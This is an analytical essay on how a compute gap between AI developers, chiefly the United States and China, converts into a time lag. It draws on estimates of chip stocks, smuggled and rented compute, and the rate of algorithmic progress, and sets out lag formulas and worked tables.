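# Converting a compute gap between AI rivals into a time gap

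## Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Developers of artificial intelligence build their most capable models using very large amounts of computing power, supplied by specialised chips, and some have far more of these chips than others. A comparison between two developers, or two countries such as the United States and China, can start from the ratio of their computing power, such as five to one or ten to one. Governments and companies mostly want to know how many months or years it will take the rival to build what the leader already has. Converting the ratio into a length of time also requires an estimate of how fast better software reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

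If a leader trains its best model on 100,000 chips and a rival trains for the same three months on 10,000 of the same kind, the rival's run contains a tenth of the arithmetic and produces a weaker model. But training methods keep improving, so the same ability takes less arithmetic every year. Once methods are ten times as efficient, 10,000 chips can do what 100,000 did at the start. The time until then is a first estimate of how far behind the rival is. It is about two years if efficiency triples every year, and one year if it rises tenfold.

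### Training compute and scaling

"Compute" means computing power. For a single training run, analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. The total is the number of chips times the speed of each times the seconds they spend working. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that training compute for notable systems has doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. The compute that a dollar buys has doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of that growth came from developers spending more on bigger clusters.

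They keep spending because a larger run reliably gives a better model. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, E is the loss that remains however much N and D grow, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. A developer with more compute can raise N and D together, which reduces both error terms. Because these terms shrink as powers of N and D, each tenfold increase in compute cuts them by about the same proportion, whether from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.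 Analysts therefore compare two developers mainly by the ratio of their compute, not the difference.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, measured by a metric such as loss, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. Performance improves smoothly with compute, but capabilities are harder to quantify and may appear abruptly. Questions about a rival are nearly always about capabilities, so any answer that starts from compute depends on an uncertain step from performance to capabilities.

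### How better software moves the curve

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho uses a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Models that share the same recipe fall on a rising line. A better technique, such as an improved way of encoding word order or a filter that removes junk from the training text, moves the line to the left, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. The factor by which the required compute falls is the compute efficiency gain. "Algorithmic efficiency" in this sense includes better data, which Ho suspects may account for most of the gains.

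The shifted line is also higher at every point, so a developer with the same compute budget gets a better model. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the access effect (the same performance with a smaller compute budget) from the performance effect (better performance with the same budget). The access effect eventually lets the rival with 10,000 chips reach a level of performance that once took 100,000. But the performance effect improves the leader's models at the same time, so Pilz and colleagues expect large investors in compute to keep reaching new capabilities first and smaller ones to reach them later. The rival can match every model the leader has already released and still remain behind.

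Their horizontal axis is money, so cheaper chips shift the curve too. Together, cheaper chips and better software cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. An analyst who starts from chips or FLOP has already counted the hardware and needs to add only the software part of the shift.

Effective compute puts the two parts into one number:

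effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose the rival trains with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of some reference year. Its effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount a developer using the reference year's methods would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early calculation of this kind at OpenAI. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that algorithms had become 25 times as efficient, which gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They warned that this was the more speculative part of their paper. The definition relies on a hypothetical experiment in which someone scales up 2012 models, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, until they reach the level of 2018.

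Ho and colleagues avoid the missing experiment by writing the passage of time into the scaling law. They let effective parameters and effective data grow by a constant percentage each year even when N and D stay fixed, and then fit the growth rates to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add, and the doubling times combine like this:

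1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

If parameter efficiency and data efficiency each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8, which is close to what they found.

All of this assumes that the line moves left without changing its slope, but the slope may change. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with the older LSTM. In Ho's account of the experiments, the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If gains grow with scale in this way, the multiplier that converts physical compute into effective compute depends on how much compute the developer has. A rival with a tenth of the chips would then get less out of the same technique than the leader.

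The paper also argues that two such changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. It extrapolates from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP up to 10²³. Ho finds the idea plausible but calls the extrapolation heroic. The simple product of compute and algorithmic efficiency remains the usual working assumption.

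### The rate of progress and the halving time

The rate of algorithmic progress, written g, is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. With g = 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Some authors prefer the halving time, h, the number of months in which the requirement falls by half. It carries the same information:

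h = 12 × ln 2 / ln g, and in the other direction g = 2^(12/h)

For g = 3, ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 3 is 1.099, so h = 12 × 0.631, or about 7.6 months.

| Rate g, per year | Compute still needed after one year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 12 months |
| 3 | 33% | 7.6 months |
| 5 | 20% | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 10% | 3.6 months |
| 20 | 5% | 2.8 months |

Papers also quote a "doubling time of effective compute", which is the same as the halving time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), for instance, gives a doubling time of roughly nine months for image models, or a g of about 2.5. Halving and doubling times both assume that the requirement falls by a steady percentage.

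Raising g from 3 to 10 cuts the halving time only roughly in half, from 7.6 months to 3.6, even though g more than triples. The lag for a given compute gap is proportional to the halving time, so it also falls by roughly half.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two things, which may advance at different speeds. Catch-up progress is how fast the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Observers can measure it fairly directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019, matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012.

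Frontier progress is the improvement in the best available capability that comes from better algorithms and data rather than more compute. Measuring it requires knowing how last year's methods would have performed with this year's compute, but developers rarely use that much compute on old methods.

It is not obvious which of the two is faster. Hernandez and Brown thought their catch-up figure understated progress, because the largest gains come when a capability first becomes possible. They suggested that scaling up an early game-playing system until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

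Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has the opposite effect. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This huge catch-up gain was possible only because someone had already trained BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability level, but Ho points out that it does not let a developer go beyond that level on the same compute budget.

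The rival with a tenth of the chips is catching up to a capability that the leader has already shown to be possible. The leader may have published some of the methods, and may sell access to the model, whose outputs the rival can learn from. The lag depends on how soon the compute needed for that capability falls to what the rival has. Frontier progress instead affects how fast the leader's best model improves in the meantime. A catch-up figure describes whichever developer was most efficient at each date, which may not be the rival in question.

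### Why observers start from hardware

AI capabilities can improve through more compute or better algorithms, as Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes in a paper on algorithms. Most outside assessments begin with compute because it is easier to observe. A large AI cluster consists of tens of thousands of chips in buildings the size of several football fields, with large power lines and cooling plants. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that people can detect such sites, count the chips and look up what each chip can do. Few companies make the most advanced chips, which also makes compute easier to track. Algorithms and data are intangible and easy to copy. A training method that halves the compute needed for a given capability may be a few pages of code on a private server, with no visible sign outside the building.

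Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a site's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing land in October 2023. Analysts judged the first hall operational in June 2025, partly because satellite images showed the coloured blur of turning fans on its cooling towers, and two more halls followed by August 2026. From the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the supply of Huawei's chips, they estimated the site's compute at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and its power at 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. That figure compares single sites, and the ratio between two countries' total compute can be quite different.

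Such counts have wide margins of error. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch said that actual cooling capacity can be twice or half what its model estimates, and that it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts. Its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that satellites cannot see the chips indoors. Satellite images are still good for checking claims. In April 2025, a builder in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structure of a new data centre was complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal which models its owner trains there. Still, if a chip count could be off by a factor of two, an analyst can state that error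 and narrow it with better images. Outsiders have no equivalent of the satellite image for a rival's training methods, and have to infer the rate of progress from models that developers have already released.

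## How large the compute gap is, and what is being compared

Horinger's 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 makes a ratio of roughly 14 to 1 in favour of the United States. Published ratios for the two countries run from about 3 to 1 up to 49 to 1. Most of them are defensible, because the analysts behind them counted different things. "The compute gap" can mean a gap in any of four quantities:

- the stock of AI chips that a country has built up
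- the compute that it adds in a year
- the compute that one project controls, such as a single company's
- the compute that goes into a single training run

The compute ratio, R, is the leader's compute divided by the rival's. It can be large when measured by the stock of chips and, at the same time, close to 1 when measured by the compute used in a training run.

### The stock of chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Why America Wins* that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and everyone else 10%, so R is 5. The group adds that a separate dataset, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts at over 500 AI supercomputers, gave the same breakdown. That dataset relies on public information, and Chinese owners publish less. For this reason, Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters,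 treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. If they are right, ratios from such counts are somewhat too high.

Barath Harithas gets a smaller ratio in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He projected 14.3 million AI accelerators for the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million for China, or about 3 to 1. His Chinese total consists of 2.69 million Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million Huawei Ascend chips, and leaves out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The Huawei figure may be too high, since SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 1.3 million units for 2024 and 2025 combined (507,000 and 805,000).

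A bigger problem is that counting chips gives a weakened export chip the same weight as Nvidia's best. Harithas himself notes that the gap in compute is larger than the gap in chips. Most analysts now convert every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic per second. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10% of the computing power. The average chip that reached China therefore had roughly half the power of the average chip worldwide.

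Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. R is then about 7. The figures come from customs records and estimates of domestic production, so they show where chips are, regardless of who owns or uses them.

A Chinese total that includes rented chips is higher. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of a world total of 20 million. The next day a ChinaTalk colleague instead estimated the computing needs of China's AI companies and got 2.8 million. The agreement is only weak support, because the colleague admits to a lot of guessing and Zakaria's number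 was already public.

### Compute added in a year

Chip sales are growing so fast that the ratio of rivals' total compute soon approaches the ratio of their new compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the latest year's chips make up 60% of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). New compute has lately raised the ratio of total compute. In the data that Banyan Hill relays, the American share of new compute rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

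How much compute China adds depends heavily on what the United States lets it buy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours export controls, projected the compute each country would obtain in 2026. With no American exports, the United States would obtain 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, and about 10 times as much if there were. If Washington approved exports of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, the United States would obtain less than 4 times as much.

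A second Institute for Progress analysis, about the older H200 chip, puts the compute advantage at 21 to 49 times if there were no exports or smuggling. The two ends of that range describe the same chips measured at different speeds, because Blackwell chips run faster on 4-bit numbers than on 8-bit ones. Unrestricted H200 exports would cut the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt the 4-bit format.

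Suppose the leader has a stock of 7 units of compute and the rival has 1. If the leader's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, it reaches 17.5 units, an increase of 10.5.

| Ratio of compute added in the year | Rival adds | Ratio of stocks after the year |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.34 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 | 8.75 | 1.8 |

One year of a different export policy could therefore move R from 13 to below 2. Which row applies is still undecided. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe American controls as at a crossroads between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement.

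Exports matter this much because China makes little AI compute at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the difference at roughly 25 times. Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get about nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would give Nvidia about 100 times as much compute as Huawei, which matches the 1% figure.

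Other estimates are similar. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes an analysis of the two companies' product plans that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and argues for tighter controls, but its figure for 2026 is about the same as Epoch's. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output is 1–2% of all American production.

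These percentages compare suppliers, so they are a poor guide to R for the two countries. Nvidia sells to the whole world, Google and Amazon also make AI chips, and China gets much of its compute from abroad. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if China imported three million H200s in 2026, Chinese chipmakers would need until at least 2028 or 2029 to supply as much compute themselves.

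### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Leaving those chips out would overstate R by a factor of about 1.5 at the median, and by 1.2 to 2.2 across the full range.

The evidence for smuggling is indirect. Epoch's analysts used sources including indictments and press reports. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6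 billion of exports.

Estimates from the same organisation can also differ depending on when they were accessed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* (2026), a widely cited database, left smuggled chips out of its Chinese total until 30 April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

A much larger leak, at least in a single episode, came through manufacturing orders. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), AI and compute researcher Lennart Heim describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through a proxy company. He estimates that they are equivalent to about a million H100s. Most tallies count the resulting Ascend chips as Chinese production, although China could not have made those dies itself.

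Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and a count by location or by ownership misses these. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute that Chinese labs can use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The analysts call their numbers illustrative, and in April they had put the overall rented share at more than a third.

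The Horinger comparison is less useful because the largest data centres serving Chinese companies may be outside China. Capacity at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, nearly nine times Horinger's capacity.

That could change under a rule the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, which requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule's effect depends on enforcement, and one exemption, for systems that recommend content, could turn out to be broad. Forecasts made before the rule now look unreliable. One, reported by ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), was that China's remote access would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s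 in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

### From countries to projects

No country trains a model with all its chips, because they are divided among companies and a good part of them are used for things other than AI development. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI has 5–10%, and DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, has barely 1%. By these estimates, OpenAI has 5 to 10 times DeepSeek's compute and Google has 15 times, although the United States as a whole has only 5 times China's.

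The ratio between the two leading projects depends on how much of its country's compute each one holds, which can be called its concentration:

R(project) = R(national) × leader's concentration ÷ rival's concentration

In the group's scenario, China has 15% of world compute and starts pooling its chips in 2026, bringing 10 of those 15 percentage points into one national project, a concentration of 67%. American compute stays scattered, and the leading company ends up with 15–20 of the country's 75 points, or 20–27%. The US has five times China's compute nationally, but its leading company has only 5 × 0.20 ÷ 0.67 = 1.5 times as much as China's project at the low end and 5 × 0.27 ÷ 0.67 = 2 times as much at the high end.

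The group calls its assumptions conservative because they favour China. It assumes almost complete pooling there, very little in the United States, and continued weak enforcement of chip controls. It also expected the national shares to stay about the same through 2027, but the American share has grown since. Using Epoch's 72% and 10% in the same calculation gives a project ratio of about 2.2 to 2.9.

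Harithas goes further, arguing that national totals are the wrong measure because China needs only enough concentrated compute for one lab to match the Americans. He thinks Beijing will probably pool its chips, and cites a national computing network, launched in 2022, that is meant to work like an electricity grid.

But pooling may be harder than the percentages suggest. Much of China's stock consists of different generations of Nvidia and Huawei chips in small clusters, and a lab cannot easily combine rented chips in Johor with a cluster in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek's 1% also shows how far China had to go to pool its compute. Meanwhile, American compute is becoming more concentrated without any government plan. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A Chinese project that pools two-thirds of a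 smaller national share, while the American leader's compute grows faster than average, ends up further behind than the AI Futures calculation implies.

### Training runs and everything else

The gap in total compute can also differ from the gap in training compute. American companies have used only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models, and the rest go to experiments and serving users. A rival that accepts fewer experiments and fewer users can put a larger fraction into the training run. If the pooled Chinese project gave its main run twice the fraction of its chips that the American leader does, the AI Futures ratio of 1.5 to 2 would fall to between 0.75 and 1. The rival can also train for longer. Half as many chips running for six months do as much arithmetic as the full number running for three, but the model arrives three months later.

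In his argument about export controls, Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot build many products, serve a large market or try out new designs cheaply. Similarly, a chip shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once, how many experiments they can run and how many people can use the results, long before it affects the best single model. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025 and thought Washington would be wrong to treat that as the failure of its chip policy.

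He estimates the wider effect by treating AI systems as "virtual employees". If each one needs a certain amount of compute, a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many, in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. The national ratio applies directly here, with no discount for concentration. A ratio in H100-equivalents may understate the advantage, because serving users also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's newer index, which includes both, shows the world's capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute alone. If the newest chips account for most of that growth, the country that buys most of them gains more than its FLOP count suggests.

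Heim acknowledges that his argument will not hold indefinitely. Training clusters grew from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025, and at some point a rival may not have enough chips even for the flagship. Weaker chips bring that point closer. Heim estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, with more power and harder engineering. Harithas similarly thought China could already match the 100,000-chip clusters of the time and might keep up as American ones grew to 300,000–500,000 chips, but that its patchwork of sources would be inadequate once a single model needed millions.

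Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend held, the record would rise almost fivefold by early 2028. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will less than double over the same period, from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

### Which ratio suits which question

To estimate when a rival could train a particular model, an analyst needs the ratio of compute between projects, or between training runs if there is evidence about those. A country's total compute stock is the right measure of how widely it can deploy AI, and a rough measure of how much research it can do. For a forecast, the compute added each year matters most.

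| Question | What to compare | Published US–China ratios |
|---|---|---|
| When could a rival train a given model? | Leading projects | 1.5–2 if China pools its chips, 5–15 on the 2024 company shares (AI Futures Project) |
| How widely can each country deploy AI? | National stocks, with rented chips included where possible | 5 in 2024 (AI Futures Project); about 7 since 2022, without rented chips (Epoch AI) |
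| Is the gap widening? | Compute added in a year | 31 without exports or smuggling, under 4 with B30A exports (Institute for Progress) |
| What could China do with only its own chips? | Huawei's output and Nvidia's | About 25 in 2026 (Somala and Bye) |

Estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of about three. Heim's commentary gives the United States 77% of total compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4, but also describes the American advantage as "roughly 10 times". Anthropic quotes a study that expects a ratio of about 11 if Washington tightens its export controls. In late 2026, *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, used a figure of roughly 16. Some of the difference reflects real growth in the gap since 2024, and some comes from decisions about how to treat smuggled chips, rented chips and number formats.

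A factor of three in R matters less for the lag than it seems, because the lag depends on the logarithm of R. The range for single projects is wider, from 1.5 to 15, and better chip counts would not narrow it much because most of it comes from whether China pools its chips. Satellites and customs records cannot reveal that decision in advance.

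## The formula that turns a compute ratio into a time lag

Suppose the leader has just finished a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the rival can use at most 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run. At g = 3, training an equally good model takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. About a month later it takes 10²⁵, and the rival can train one. A compute ratio of 10 therefore gives a lag of about 25 months.

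### A rival with fixed compute

The same steps work for any numbers. Let C be the compute that the leader's model took. After t years of progress that both sides share, an equally good model takes C/g^t. The rival has C/R. The lag, T, is the time at which the two are equal:

C/g^T = C/R, so g^T = R, and T = ln R / ln g

C cancels, so the lag depends on the ratio and not on the size of the leader's run. For R = 10 and g = 3, the lag is ln R / ln g = 2.303 / 1.099 = 2.10 years, or 25 months.

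Multiplying the halving time by the number of halvings that bring R down to 1 gives the same answer with easier arithmetic. A tenfold ratio takes 3.3 halvings, or 25 months at 7.6 months each. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* restates three published rates as halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, which would make the tenfold lag 27, 20 and 25 months. One estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has a halving time of two months, which would make the lag less than seven months.

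### A rival whose compute grows

Few rivals stand still. Let h be the factor by which the rival's compute grows in a year. (The same letter stood for the halving time earlier; from here on it means only this growth factor.) After t years the rival has C × h^t / R, while the model it wants to match takes C/g^t. The two meet when (g × h)^T = R, so

T = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

The rival's effective compute now grows by a factor of g × h a year, because the gains from better methods and more chips multiply. With g = 3 and h = 5, it grows 15-fold a year, and the rival covers the tenfold gap in 10 months instead of 25.

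A fivefold h is a little above the historical trend. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, and about 4.4-fold a year after February 2022. At 4.4, the lag for a tenfold compute gap is 10.7 months. But the 90% confidence interval for the 4.4 figure runs from 1.5 to 11.8, which gives lags of 18 months and 8 months respectively. The trend pools developers from many countries, and the compute of a rival under export controls may grow more slowly.

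| Compute ratio R | Halvings in R | Lag if the rival's compute is fixed (g = 3) | Lag if it grows fivefold a year (g = 3, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 8 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 18 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 25 months | 10 months |
| 31 | 5.0 | 38 months | 15 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 50 months | 20 months |

Raising the compute ratio from 10 to 100 adds as many months of lead as raising it from 1 to 10. A leader that gave up half its compute would lose the same amount of time, about three months in the last column, whether it started at 100 to 1 or at 4 to 1. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* relies on this when it argues that American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than people expect.

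### When the leader keeps building

The compute the leader adds from now on doesn't change when the rival reaches the leader's current model, but it does affect the lag for every later model. Let H be the yearly growth factor of the leader's compute. If H equals h, the ratio and the lag both stay the same. With g = 3 and both sides growing fivefold a year, a rival that is ten months behind today will still be ten months behind in three years, even though the absolute difference in chips will have grown 125-fold.

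Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to algorithms. If both sides gain equally from a new technique, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. The essay tentatively suggests that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs has not changed much so far, and that this explains why the capability gap has also held roughly steady.

If the leader's compute grows faster, the ratio after s years is R × (H/h)^s. Its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the lag for a model that the leader finishes in year s is

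T(s) = (ln R + s × (ln H − ln h)) / (ln g + ln h)

The lag changes linearly over time. If R = 10 and g = 3, and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year while the rival's grows threefold, the lag starts at 12.6 months and lengthens by 2.8 months a year, reaching about 21 months after three years. The compute ratio rises from 10 to 46 over the same period.

Unequal growth also means that the rival's lag can be measured in two ways, which give different results. In this example the rival needs 12.6 months to match the leader's newest model, a wait that depends on how fast the rival's effective compute grows (ninefold a year). The rival's own newest model is as good as the one the leader had 10.2 months ago, if the leader's effective compute was already growing 15-fold a year. The difference is large for a rival with fixed compute, which would match a ten-month-old model today but need 25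 months to match the latest one. Comparing the release dates of existing models gives the age of the model the rival can match now. A forecast of when the rival will reach a new capability should use the wait instead.

### Adding a diffusion delay

Up to this point the rival has used every new method on the day the leader did. Suppose instead that methods reach it after a delay of d years. At time T the rival is then using the leader's methods from d years earlier, and its algorithms have improved by g^(T − d) instead of g^T. Setting g^(T − d) × h^T equal to R and taking logarithms gives

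T = (ln R + d × ln g) / (ln g + ln h)

The numerator is the distance the rival has to cover, and the denominator is its speed. In the numerator, ln R is the shortfall in chips. The term d × ln g is the shortfall in methods, meaning the efficiency gains that the leader already uses and the rival does not. With g = 3 and a six-month delay, the rival's methods are 1.7 times less efficient, so a tenfold gap in compute becomes a 17-fold gap in effective compute. In the denominator, ln g is the part of the rival's speed that comes from better methods, and ln h is the part that comes from more chips.

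If the rival's compute is fixed, the lag grows by the full delay, so a six-month delay raises it from 25 months to 31. If the rival's compute grows fivefold a year, the same delay adds only 2.4 months, because the rival's new chips make up for part of the missing efficiency while it waits. The formula gives a lag even at R = 1, since a rival with equal compute and six-month-old methods is still 2.4 months behind when compute grows fivefold a year.

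In practice, d seems to be a matter of months. Epoch AI points out that even a company that immediately knew how to copy a new model's methods would have to start a new training run, which might take three months. Working out which methods matter takes longer. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. With g = 3 and h = 5, delays of three and seven months would bring the lag from a tenfold compute gap to 11.4 and 13 months. Either delay changes the lag less than whether the rival's compute is growing.

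### Matching an old model while the leader moves on

T is the time the rival takes to reach the leader's current position, and the leader will have moved ahead by then. Pilz and colleagues built the access effect and the performance effect into a small formal model. A developer's compute budget b depends on its spending i and on how much compute a dollar buys: b = f_h(i). The performance p of its AI model depends on that budget and on algorithmic efficiency: p = f_a(b). Both functions improve every year, so a given p takes less spending (the access effect) and a given i buys a higher p (the performance effect). Both effects apply to the largest spender as much as to anyone else.

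*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, illustrated scaling in January 2025 with made-up numbers in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. The same numbers can show the two effects side by side. Suppose the leader spends $100 million and the rival $10 million, neither ever spends more, and efficiency rises tenfold every 25 months, as it does at g = 3 if hardware prices stay constant.

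| Months from the start | Leader's model solves | Rival's model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 80% | 60% |
| 50 | 100% | 80% |
| 75 | 100% | 100% |

The access effect takes the rival to 60% after 25 months, as the formula predicts, but by then the performance effect has taken the leader to 80%. The rival keeps matching the leader's old models and stays one step behind until month 50, when the leader has solved all the tasks.

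Pilz and colleagues call a limit on how well a task can be done a performance ceiling. Their example is software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and has had little room to improve since. Near a ceiling, the follower still reaches the last level 25 months after the leader, but the leader then has no performance advantage left. It may keep other advantages, such as customers who are used to its products. Where there is no ceiling, the remaining gap can matter a lot. Amodei suggests that another factor of ten in training might separate an undergraduate's skill from that of someone with a PhD. Pilz and colleagues note that even a small lead can be very valuable in trading or a lawsuit, where the point is to beat an opponent.

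Their model holds spending constant rather than chips. The hardware that a dollar buys has improved about twofold every two years, so a rival on a fixed budget still has an h of about 1.4. At g = 3, a tenfold compute gap then gives a lag of 19 months instead of 25. They describe three kinds of developer: large investors, secondary developers with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research groups. If the secondary developer has a tenth of the leader's budget and the individual a thousandth, the secondary developer reaches the leader's current capability after about 19 months and the individual after about 57, by which time the leader's effective compute has grown a thousandfold.

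The leaders have not kept their spending constant, and Pilz and colleagues drop that assumption later in the paper. They cite an estimate that large developers double their spending on training every two years. At that rate, a rival with a fixed budget would fall about three months further behind each year. Spending grows much faster in their own example. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, a rise of about 2.8-fold a year. At that pace, the rival would fall more than eight months further behind each year.

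### Testing published conversions

Analysts rarely show how they convert a ratio into a lag, but the formula can be reversed to find the growth rate their figures imply. A ratio R paired with a lag of T years implies that the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of R^(1/T) a year. That rate can be compared with about 13-fold a year, the result of multiplying g = 3 by the 4.4-fold annual trend in training compute.

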